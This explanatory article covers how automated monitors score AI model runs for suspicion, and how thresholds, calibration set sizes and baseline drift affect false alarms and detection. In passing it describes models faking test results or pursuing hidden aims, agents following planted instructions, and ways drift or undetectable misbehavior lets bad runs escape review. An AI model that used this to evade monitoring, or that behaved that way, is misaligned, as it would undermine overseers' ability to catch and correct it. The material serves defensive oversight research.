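# How suspicion scores for AI models depend on a stable baseline of honest behavior

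## What a suspicion score is compared with

AI developers use automated monitors to look for misbehavior because models produce more activity than people could read. A monitor is a model, classifier or rule that reads another model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and assigns it a suspicion score, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. The score often covers a whole run, which is a model's complete attempt at a task, including its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity, then a second AI model acts as reviewer, then agents investigate, and finally people respond.

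Suppose a monitor gives one run a suspicion score of 70 out of 100. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether to worry. The run is unusual and probably deserves a look if 4 of the last 1,000 honest runs scored 70 or more, but it is routine if 300 of them did. An honest run is one in which the model pursues the assigned task and no hidden aim, and the honest baseline is the distribution of suspicion scores that honest runs receive. Interpreting the score fully also requires knowing how often misbehaving runs score that high. But those runs are rare and researchers have to stage most of them, so in practice they rely mainly on the honest baseline.

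An operator picks a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a run. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs flagged. The detection rate, which security papers call the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of misbehaving runs flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so the operator has to trade missed misbehavior against false alarms. The operator usually fixes a target false-positive rate in advance, but the realized rate, the one that occurs in use, can be quite different.

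Even a small false-positive rate matters because honest runs far outnumber bad ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve misbehavior. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate would flag about 100 honest runs and 8 bad ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The audit budget is the number of runs that people or costly reviewers can examine. With a budget of 50, about half of the flagged runs would go unread.

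Research papers often summarize a monitor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three honest runs score 10, 30 and 60, and two misbehaving runs score 50 and 80. The misbehaving run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered and does not set a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that an equal shift in every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can push harmless cases over the threshold. If all five scores rise by 20 points, a threshold of 65 that used to pass every honest run now flags one of them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues,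 2026) repeats an older objection by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high for any operator to tolerate.

### Three uses of the score

The most familiar use is to flag every run above a stored threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues, who study detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), write the procedure out. The operator collects a calibration set, meaning a sample of honest runs or, in their case, harmless prompts. The monitor scores every member. The threshold is then the score that a chosen share α of the set exceeds:

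τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

C is the calibration set, s(x) is the score of case x, and Q₁₋α is the value with a fraction 1 − α of the scores at or below it. With 1,000 honest runs and a target of 1%, ten runs score above the threshold τ. Tehabsim and colleagues use a 5% target to match earlier evaluations and 1% as the stricter setting for real use. They measure the actual rate by counting flags on harmless prompts that were not used to set τ.

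A flag can trigger further review rather than settle the matter. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its first-layer classifiers in order to catch as much as possible, and uses more expensive layers to review whatever they flag. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to further review, in case they missed something.

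An operator can also report a score as a percentile. In the case where 4 of 1,000 stored honest runs scored 70 or higher, the run that scored 70 is above 99.6% of them. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score because the reader doesn't need to know the monitor's scale. But readers can easily mistake the 99.6% for the chance that the run is misbehaving. It isn't, for the same reason that most flags in the earlier example were false alarms.

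Such percentiles share some of their statistics with conformal prediction, which puts error bounds on predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use scores that rise as a case departs from the trends in the reference data. The error bounds require exchangeability, which means that the stored cases and the new one would be equally likely to turn up in any order. If a new honest run is exchangeable with the stored honest runs, it has about a 1% chance of scoring in their top 1%. Without exchangeability, that chance could be higher or lower. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model.

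Flagging runs above a threshold and reporting a percentile make the same comparison, between a run's score and a stored baseline of honest runs. Flagging every run above the baseline's 99th percentile, for example, sets a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest runs. Both methods become unreliable when the baseline no longer represents current honest runs.

Auditing the top of a batch requires no stored baseline. The operator might sort one day's 500 runs by score and examine the top 20. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns the choice of AI-generated answers for human review, states formally that with a fixed number of review slots, only the ordering of the scores affects the selection. Any transformation that preserves the order selects the same cases, so the scores need no calibration. Insider-threat research, which looks for employees who misuse their access, has long measured detectors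 this way. *ADSAGE* (2020), for instance, sets a daily budget of k users and measures the share of malicious users who fall among the k most suspicious.

The batch audit, in which reviewers read the day's 20 highest-scoring runs, still depends on honest behavior. Adding 15 points to every run's score doesn't change which runs they read, but a change in the mix of honest runs can. Suppose 30 of the day's 500 runs are honest, authorized security tests that all score above 80 because they involve scanning networks and reading passwords. A misbehaving run that scores 75 would have been in the top 20 yesterday, but today it isn't reviewed. The audit also doesn't hold the false-positive rate constant, because reviewers read 20 runs whether none of the day's runs deserve attention or 60 do.

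*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares two approaches in computer security: a stored threshold, which lets the workload vary, and a fixed daily quota, which keeps the workload predictable but lets the detection rate vary. The researchers set thresholds on three test environments, aiming for at most ten false positives a day, and applied them unchanged to seven others. One detection system averaged 11 false positives a day and exceeded ten in four of the seven environments. It had a detection rate of 71% but produced about 113 case files a day. When a simulated team read only the ten highest-scored files each day, the detection rate was 46%, and doubling the quota to twenty raised it to only 54%.

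### What can change the baseline

Baseline drift is a change in the honest baseline between when it is estimated and when it is used. Recalibration means estimating the baseline again and resetting the threshold. Xie approaches drift through statistical process control, which factories use to detect changes in a production line. An operator sets an alarm to control false alarms under a "reference regime", and the alarm's error rate applies only to that regime. Xie lists the parts of a language-model system that may shift, which are the prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, the feedback from users, and the policy on refusals. Five sources of drift matter most for suspicion scores.

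The baseline depends most obviously on the agent's task. An agent that fixes spelling in documents gives a monitor little to flag, while an agent that rotates passwords routinely does suspicious-looking things because its job requires them. Even a change of format may be enough to shift the baseline. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a threshold that raised no alert on 192 legitimate agent replies, then flagged 69 of 192 from one model after both the request templates and the source formats had changed. New tools have a similar effect even when the task stays the same. If the spelling agent is given a command line, its honest runs may include deleted files and network requests that the stored runs never contained.

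Session length is easier to overlook. Some monitors score each step and flag the run if any step crosses the threshold, so a longer run has more chances to be flagged. If each honest step had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing, the monitor would flag about 2% of honest 20-step runs and 39% of honest 500-step runs. Steps within a real run tend to resemble one another, so the rate still rises with length, but probably more slowly. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which presents a detector of coordinated network probing by many software agents, accounts for length by setting its threshold from the highest score in each of 299 complete harmless streams of web requests. The paper limits the resulting guarantee to one alarm decision per stream, for streams of comparable length.

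A new version of the monitored model can shift the baseline in two ways. It may behave differently while staying honest, perhaps by writing longer reasoning or trying more approaches before settling on one, and the scores from a monitor that reads text will reflect the difference. Or its internal activity may change while its visible behavior stays the same. This second kind of change matters for probes, the small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. In the setting that Shire and Kim study, a developer replaces the underlying model but keeps the probe and its threshold. The probe was not trained on the new model's internal activity, so scores can change even on the same prompts.

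The monitor can change too. Shire and Kim cite earlier work on security software by Berlin, who recalibrated at each release because retraining a detector changes its scores. Scores can also change without full retraining when a monitor keeps a library of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues separate this reference data from the calibration set because it affects the scores themselves, not only the threshold. One detector they test, MTK, holds 1,600 example prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It finds the harmless examples nearest to a new prompt and counts how many malicious examples are even nearer. Replacing some of the examples can therefore change the score the same prompt receives.

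The things that shift a model's honest baseline usually change together. A new model version often comes with new tools, and people then give it longer and harder tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models observed in real use. If average scores rise after a release, the honest baseline may have moved or the new model may be misbehaving more, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

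### Profiles of normal use

The method is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed that a computer system keep statistical profiles of how each user normally behaves and treat departures from them as possible break-ins. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine-learning versions of this idea that did well in research were so seldom used on operational networks. Part of their answer was that normal traffic varies far more than people expect, that errors can do serious harm, and that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. All of these problems also apply to suspicion scores.

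A profile also takes time to learn. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) describes a detector that starts with no training and learns from a stream of employee activity. For the first few days it gave every user a very high anomaly score because it had not yet learned what was normal. After it had, most of the malicious cases scored above the 95th percentile for their day, and the best version of the system reached a 90% detection rate with 250 cases reviewed each day.

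AI control evaluations test oversight of models that may be working against their overseers. They too use honest runs as the comparison group, as in *Control OSWorld* (2026).

### Harmless requests and honest runs

Much of the available evidence on drift measures benign inputs, meaning harmless user requests, rather than honest runs. Tehabsim and colleagues take theirs from a curated collection of instructions and two collections of real users' prompts, and Shire and Kim also use benign prompts. In these experiments, the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags, and the user is the one under suspicion.

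When the baseline consists of honest runs, the suspicion is about the model. Benign and harmful inputs can each lead to honest or dishonest runs. If a user asks for a harmless bug fix and the model fakes the test results, the input is benign but the run is dishonest. A model that openly carries out a harmful request with no hidden aim has produced an honest run, however undesirable.

Thresholds and percentiles are calculated the same way for prompts and for runs, so experiments on benign inputs are good evidence that a stored threshold can fail and of how it fails. They are weaker evidence of how much scores drift across honest runs. A prompt is a single short text, while a run may involve hundreds of steps with tools, so there is no particular reason to expect the same amount of drift.

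Labels for honest runs are also less reliable than labels for harmless prompts. A person can usually tell whether a prompt is harmless by reading it, but to label a run honest, a reviewer has to rule out a hidden aim, which a capable model might not reveal. If the calibration set includes dishonest runs with high scores, the threshold rises and the monitor flags fewer runs like them.

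## How the honest baseline is estimated, and how many runs it takes

An operator estimates the honest baseline from a calibration set of honest runs, which should not have been used to train the monitor. With 1,000 runs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the operator can set the threshold at the 990th score, counting from the lowest, so that ten runs score above it. This makes the rate 1% among the stored runs, but the operator cares about the rate among future honest runs, which may differ because the 1,000 runs are only a sample.

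*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models that screen email for phishing, gives an example of how a slightly higher false-positive rate than intended adds work for human analysts. At a rate of 1%, the screen sends them 500 legitimate emails a day. If the true rate is 1.5%, it sends 750. Tuning a threshold on a validation set does not guarantee that the true rate will stay at or below the target.

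### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value is a more careful version of the percentile. With n stored honest runs, it is:

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula but counts honest scores at or below the new run's score, because low scores are the suspicious ones in its setup. In the earlier example, where 4 of 1,000 honest runs scored 70 or more, a new run that scores 70 gets (1 + 4)/1,001, or about 0.005. The extra 1s count the new run itself. If that run is honest and exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so it has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less.

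The number of stored honest runs limits how small a p-value can get. With 99 honest runs, a new run that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 1/100, the lowest possible. It gets that value whether it beats the highest honest score narrowly or by 50 points. An operator who wants to flag only runs with p-values of 0.001 or less needs at least 999 honest runs.

The 1% chance is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one, and it may give a higher false-positive rate. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that shows how much the true rate varies between calibration sets. If the scores are continuous, so that ties essentially never happen, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of honest runs, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 1,000 honest runs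 and a 1% target, the true rate averages 1% and ranges from about 0.5% to 1.6% across the middle 90% of calibration sets.

The relative size of this spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on nα, the number of honest calibration runs expected above the threshold. If that number is 10, the typical error is about a third of the target. Reducing the error to a tenth of the target takes 100 runs above the threshold, which at a 1% target means 10,000 honest runs in total.

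An unrepresentative sample of baseline runs biases every later decision in the same direction. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents monitors that predict whether an agent's run is about to fail, so its baseline is made up of successful runs rather than honest ones. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, the researchers used 718 successful runs to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. All 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded that rate on the test runs, with averages for the six settings between 10.8% and 13.1%. Every version used the same calibration runs and the same test runs, so the 18 misses aren't independent.

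P-values from one calibration set share its chance errors, which do more damage when an operator combines the p-values to test whether anything in a batch is wrong. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, which these are not. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time. They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, still works on average.

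### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

An operator with only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is at most 1%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows which score in the sorted list to use as the threshold for this guarantee.

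Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all honest runs exceed. Nobody knows q, but any threshold below it flags more than 1% of honest runs. Suppose the operator uses the kth smallest of n calibration scores as the threshold. That score lies below q only if at least k of the n scores do. Each score has a 99% chance of lying below q, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a very biased coin. For a general target α, this gives:

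P(true false-positive rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The two sides are equal when scores are continuous. The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the monitor works.

With 1,000 honest runs, using the 990th score as the threshold misses the 1% target about 58% of the time. It misses whenever ten or fewer of the calibration runs score above q, and ten is the expected number. The conformal rule of flagging p-values of 0.01 or less amounts to using the 991st score, which misses about 46% of the time. Tong and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with a 5% target. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 cases of the class they wanted to protect from false alarms, and set a threshold for each in the usual way. Only about half of the thresholds met the target,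 and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

Moving up the list lowers the risk quickly. The 995th score fails 6.6% of the time and the 996th fails 2.9% of the time. Scores above the 996th fail even less often, but using them as the threshold catches fewer misbehaving runs, so the 996th gives the highest detection that meets the 95% requirement. With this threshold, the true false-positive rate averages 0.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept, and some misbehaving runs go unflagged as a result. More data brings the average closer to the accepted rate. With 10,000 honest runs, the operator can leave 83 above the threshold, and the true rate averages about 0.84%.

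The same bound gives the smallest usable calibration set. The most cautious threshold it can offer is the highest honest score, which fails only if all n scores lie below q. That has probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so to keep the chance of failure at or below δ, the operator needs:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A 1% target with 95% confidence requires 299 honest runs. With 298, the chance of failure is still just over 5%. The table compares this number with the minimum for the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average.

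| Target false-positive rate | Honest runs needed for the average guarantee | Honest runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs needed to set a threshold, and meeting them does not guarantee detection. If one of 299 honest runs scored 98 out of 100, the monitor would flag only runs above 98.

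In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a web agent's internal activity before each action and predict whether its task will fail. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent tasks without a failure, which is below the minimum for even a 10% false-positive target. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor could never raise an alarm and had no false positives.

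An operator with too few runs could assume a shape for the score distribution and extrapolate from it. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) does this for medical data by assuming bell-shaped distributions, which removes the minimum sample size. Its motivating example has 31 patients with a rare lung cancer, where a method that assumes no shape would need 59. The assumption is riskier for suspicion scores, because the threshold depends on the far upper tail, and a small sample contains almost no information about that tail's shape. A few honest runs with odd but legitimate tasks could make the tail much heavier than a bell curve's.

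### Steps, responses and whole runs

A false-positive rate of 1% is ambiguous unless the operator specifies whether it is per step or per run. If each honest step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor flags about 39% of honest 50-step runs. For any kind of dependence between steps, Gao gives a lower limit of 1% of runs, reached when the same runs trigger false alarms at every step, and an upper limit of 50%, reached when no run has more than one false alarm. The rate per step alone can't narrow this range, and neither can scoring more steps.

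The remedy is to calibrate on the score that decides whether a run is reviewed. If one high-scoring step is enough to flag a run, the operator records the highest step score in each honest run and sorts those maximums. Each run then contributes one number, which reflects its length and any dependence between its steps. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this method to agents, using successful runs as the baseline and a binomial bound to choose which of the sorted maximums to use as the threshold. *PrefixGuard* also calibrates on run maximums.

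Using a larger unit can greatly reduce how many unsafe cases a monitor catches. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions in the data they read. An attempt counts as safe if the agent doesn't follow them. Gao grouped repeated attempts at the same task into a case, counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt in it, and recalibrated for each group size. With one attempt per case and a 5% false-alarm target, a monitor that read only visible text caught 5 of 14 cases with an unsafe attempt. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38. The numbers are small, but the drop makes sense because the highest of ten safe scores is usually higher than a single one, which raises the threshold.

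Calibrating on the wrong unit can also inflate a published result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe reading a model's internal activity caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The described method averages the probe's scores over the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each response, then sets a threshold that 1% of the calibration responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated on whole responses, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

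The drop in detection implies that the token-based threshold was too lenient, so the 96% detection rate came with a false-positive rate above 1% on the calibration responses. This is a little surprising, because averages normally vary less than the individual values behind them, which would make the threshold too strict. One possible reason is that long responses supply most of the tokens, while short responses, whose averages are noisier, supply most of the extreme averages. Nobody can therefore assume that a threshold from the wrong unit errs on the safe side.

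Monitors with a memory complicate the estimate further, because one decision can affect later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor checks successive windows of sensor data from an engine, compares the engine's predicted remaining life with recent predictions it has accepted, and passes anything implausible to a person. Its baseline is clean sensor data rather than honest runs. Neighboring windows share 29 of their 30 operating cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also keeps rejected predictions out of its memory, so it compares later windows with older data and becomes more likely to reject them too.

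The researchers compared two ways of calibrating this monitor for a 5% target on simulated jet engines. When they treated each window as a separate case and the monitor remembered five predictions, it escalated 14.0% of clean windows. For one engine in ten, it escalated about a third of the windows or more. They then ran the monitor over each engine's whole history and widened the thresholds until the average share of escalated windows met the target, with an allowance for the limited number of engines. This reduced the share on other engines to 3.4%. With a memory of 30 predictions, calibrating by window already gave 2.7%, and the whole-history method changed nothing. Calibrating by window can therefore meet the target, but users can't tell from the method itself when it has failed.

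The whole-history method needs at least 19 engines for a 5% target, however many windows each engine supplies. This is the same minimum the table gives for the average guarantee. Arunkumar and colleagues could not apply the method to a third dataset, which had only two histories. Their guarantee covers the average share of windows escalated, not the share of engines that ever trigger an alarm.

### Repeated tasks and tied scores

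Treating whole runs as the unit still doesn't make them independent. An operator can easily produce 1,000 honest runs by having a model attempt ten tasks 100 times each, but those runs provide very little information about other tasks. If one of the ten tasks involves deleting files, most of its 100 runs may score high, and if none does, the calibration set won't show how the monitor scores file deletion.

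Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlation between runs of the same task. If each task has m runs, and r is the correlation between two runs of the same task in whether they exceed the threshold, then n runs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. With 100 runs per task and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, well short of the 299 needed for a 1% target with 95% confidence.

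How much the repetition matters depends on which tasks the model will be given. If it will keep doing the same ten tasks in the same proportions, 1,000 random runs of them are a fair sample. If new tasks will keep arriving, the number of distinct tasks is a better measure of sample size. The largest dataset in *PrefixGuard* has 34,397 runs but only 89 tasks, which by this measure is enough for a 5% target but far too few for 1%. All 89 tasks appear in both the calibration runs and the test runs, so the measured false-alarm rates are little evidence of how the monitor would perform on new tasks. The paper lists performance on unseen tasks as unmeasured.

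Ties cause a different problem. Language-model monitors often give round numbers, so many runs can share a score. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 honest runs score above 90 and another 30 score exactly 90. The monitor flags 0.2% of these runs if it flags only scores above 90, and 3.2% if it also flags scores of exactly 90, so no threshold gives a rate close to 1%.

As Gao points out, the order-statistic bound still holds when scores are tied, as long as the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Ties then push the true false-positive rate below the target, which reduces detection. A monitor that also flags scores equal to the threshold loses the guarantee. Breaking ties at random would bring the rate back toward the target, but reviewers would then see one run and not another with the same score.

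Ties can even keep a monitor from ever raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* also presents a simplified version of its monitor, meant to be easier to interpret, which sorts each moment of a run into one of a few states and gives each state a fixed risk score. On a benchmark of web tasks, there were 136 successful calibration runs, and a 10% target allowed at most 12 of them above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the version, reached the riskiest state and so tied for the highest score. The threshold therefore had to be set too high for any state to trigger an alarm. The simplified monitor still ranked runs well, scoring at least 90% as high as the original on a standard measure of ranking quality. An operator could have used it to choose the highest-scoring runs in a batch to audit, although ties would have left some of the choices to chance.

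### The assumption behind the guarantees

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the calibration runs are honest and that future honest runs come from the same distribution. Conformal p-values require only that the runs be exchangeable, while the 95% confidence bound also requires them to be independent. If honest behavior changes after calibration, collecting more runs from the old distribution makes the estimate of the old baseline more precise but doesn't correct for the change.

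In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, a carefully calibrated threshold produced more than twice the intended maximum rate of false alarms when the user tasks changed. Gao used 100 calibration cases of ten attempts each to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, would produce false alarms in no more than 8.9% of cases. Gao then kept the model, monitor and threshold fixed but tested them on cases from different user tasks. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a false alarm rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%, so Gao concludes that the two sets differed.

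## What a change in honest scores does to flags and rankings

A small shift in scores can cause an excess of false alarms like the one Gao found. Suppose the scores of honest runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of misbehaving runs follow the same curve centered on 3. A threshold of 2.326 then gives a 1% false-positive rate and a 75% detection rate. Real scores seldom follow such simple distributions, and the rates would differ for other distributions, but the same kinds of error occur.

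### Drift under a fixed threshold

Now suppose honest scores rise by 0.5, perhaps because a new tool makes ordinary work look slightly riskier. The false-positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%, so 10,000 honest runs produce about 340 false alarms instead of 100. Detection stays at 75% if misbehaving scores haven't moved, but reviewers who only have time for 100 alarms will miss some of the real cases among those they don't read.

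A rise in honest scores multiplies the false-positive rate more when the target is stricter, because a bell curve thins out faster farther from the middle. The same rise of 0.5 would take a 10% rate to 22%, about double, and a 0.1% rate to 0.48%, almost five times as high. The false-positive rate can also rise when the average score doesn't change. If honest scores keep a mean of 0 but their standard deviation grows to 1.2, a 1% rate rises to 2.6%.

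An operator who notices the extra alarms can bring false positives back to 1% by raising the threshold to 2.826. Detection then stays at 75% if the misbehaving runs' scores also rose by 0.5, but falls to 57% if those scores didn't change. The operator often won't have enough misbehaving runs to know which happened, though the cause of the drift gives a hint. Longer reasoning might slightly raise the scores of all runs, while a batch of unusual but legitimate tasks would raise only the honest scores.

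Falling scores are harder to notice than rising ones. Suppose honest and misbehaving scores both fall by 0.5 and nobody resets the threshold. The false positive rate drops to 0.24% and the detection rate to 57%. In 10,000 runs of which 10 misbehave, the monitor used to raise about 100 false alarms and catch seven or eight of the ten. Now it raises about 24 and catches five or six. The share of flags that are real rises from 7% to 19%, so the monitor looks better to reviewers, who get no report of the misbehaving runs it now misses.

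| Change in scores | False positives at the old threshold | Detection at the old threshold | Detection after a reset to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Honest runs rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 57% |
| Both rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 75% |
| Honest runs fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 75% | 88% |
| Both fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 75% |

### Drift in a ranked audit

Reviewing the top-scoring runs in each batch removes the need for a stored threshold, but drift in honest scores can still hide a misbehaving run. Suppose a batch has 10,000 honest runs and one misbehaving run that scores 3. About 14 honest runs outrank it, so an audit of the top 50 finds it. If honest scores rise by 0.5, about 62 outrank it, and the audit misses it roughly 95% of the time. If the misbehaving run's score also rose by 0.5, no rank would change.

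The scores of misbehaving runs vary around 3, so a fairer measure averages over them. The top-50 audit catches about 66% of misbehaving runs before honest scores rise and 47% after. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.961, because it compares every misbehaving run with every honest run, while the audit depends only on the highest-scoring half percent of runs.

Auditing the 50 highest-scoring runs in 10,000 works like a threshold that resets with every batch to flag 0.5% of runs. In both cases, when only honest scores rise, the cutoff rises with them and misbehaving runs fall below it.

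### Drift from the mix of tasks

The honest baseline can move when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model handles every task exactly as before. Suppose 90% of honest runs are task A and 10% are task B, and the monitor flags 0.5% of the task A runs and 5.5% of the task B runs. The overall false-positive rate is 0.45% + 0.55% = 1%. If users then split their work evenly between the two tasks, the rate rises to 0.25% + 2.75% = 3%. Comparing each task's false-positive rate with its own history would show no change.

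Raising the threshold to restore a 1% false-positive rate overall lowers detection on both tasks. Suppose scores within each task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and misbehaving runs average 3 points above honest runs of the same task. The threshold then has to rise from 2.33 to about 2.81. Detection falls from 92% to 82% on task B and from 66% to 48% on task A. On task A, the monitor was flagging only one honest run in 200 even before the increase.

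An increase in misbehaving runs does not by itself change the false-positive or detection rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that limits on both kinds of error still hold when class proportions change, as long as the distribution within each class stays fixed. But the honest class here covers a mix of tasks, and changing that mix changes the class's distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

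### What scores alone cannot settle

Suppose traffic used to be entirely honest, with a flag rate of 1%, and the rate rises to 1.5%. If π is the share of runs that misbehave, then:

flag rate = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × detection rate

With the old rates of 1% and 75%, π comes to about 0.7%. Out of 10,000 runs, 68 would then be misbehaving, and the monitor would flag 51 of them along with 99 honest ones. But the flag rate would also be 1.5% if no run misbehaved and honest scores had risen by just 0.16. A smaller rise combined with fewer misbehaving runs could produce the same rate, because the operator has one observed number and three unknowns.

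The full set of scores contains more information than the flag rate. A rise of 0.16 in every score lifts the median by 0.16, whereas 68 misbehaving runs in 10,000 lift it by less than 0.01. An operator who knew that honest drift moves every score equally could tell these apart. But honest drift can also affect only some runs. If 68 of the runs are authorized security tests whose scores cluster around 3, the distribution looks just as it would with 68 misbehaving runs, and no threshold separates the two cases.

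A related difficulty remains even when the honest baseline hasn't moved. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, study classifiers that meet kinds of cases absent from their training data. They write the mixture as:

F = (1 − ν)G + νH

In monitoring, F is the distribution of current scores, H is the known honest baseline, G is the distribution of all other scores, and ν is the honest share. Knowing F and H exactly doesn't determine ν, because some of the runs that score like honest ones could belong to G without changing F. The scores determine only the largest possible honest share, which is the lowest ratio of F's density to H's.

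To recover ν itself, Sanderson and Scott assume that no portion of G is distributed like H. The worked example meets this condition because its two bell curves have equal width and different means. The condition fails if a model sometimes misbehaves in ways the monitor can't detect. If 136 runs misbehave and half of them score just as honest runs do, the scores fit 68 misbehaving runs equally well. *DEDPUL* (2019) presents a method for the same kind of mixture that estimates the largest possible share of honest runs, though the true share may be lower. For a monitor with an unchanged baseline, this yields a minimum amount of misbehavior. If the baseline has moved, even the minimum can be wrong, because the 68 honest security tests would count toward it.

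An operator could instead drop the stored baseline and learn what is normal from the current batch. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) examine when this can work if most of n measurements follow one bell curve of unknown center and width and the other k can take any values. If more than half follow the curve, it can in principle be identified from the data. But a method can limit false alarms and perform as well as if the curve were known only if k is small compared with n/log n. They call the approach questionable once real signals make up around 10% of the data.

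Misbehavior should normally be much rarer than that, so the limit on k is probably less of a problem for a monitor than the assumption that honest scores follow a single bell curve. Honest scores from several tasks may not follow one, and a small cluster of scores from honest security tests would land among the outliers. In a simulated batch of 1,000 with 150 real signals, Roquain and Verzelen show that using the wrong center or width for the curve can cause either many more false discoveries or a loss of true ones.

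The same ambiguity affects automatic change detectors. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents software that can accumulate evidence from a stream of p-values and raise an alarm when the stream no longer looks like the reference data. In the paper's demonstration, a growing share of anomalies triggers the alarm, but honest drift that produced the same run of small p-values would trigger it too. The user decides how to respond to an alarm.

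Choosing between the explanations requires evidence from outside the scores, and here reading a few flagged runs would help a lot. If misbehavior explains the rise, about a third of the 150 flagged runs are bad, and a random sample of ten flagged runs would include at least one bad run about 98% of the time. This check assumes that reviewers recognize misbehavior when they read it.

### What guarantees survive a shift

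The 95% confidence bound in the previous section comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits errors on one class, the protected class, and then minimizes errors on the other. For a monitor, the protected class is honest runs. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, study classification when the data come from one setting, the source, but the rule is used in another, the target. If the protected class changes between them, a rule that meets the error limit on the source may not meet it on the target.

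A safety margin chosen in advance doesn't solve this, as the worked example shows. After honest scores rise by 0.5, a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 2.826, which flags only 0.24% of the old honest runs. The operator would have had to aim for 0.24% on the old data, but couldn't have worked out that number from the old data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers covered only shifts in the other class. That case is easier because a limit on false positives still holds when honest runs stay the same.

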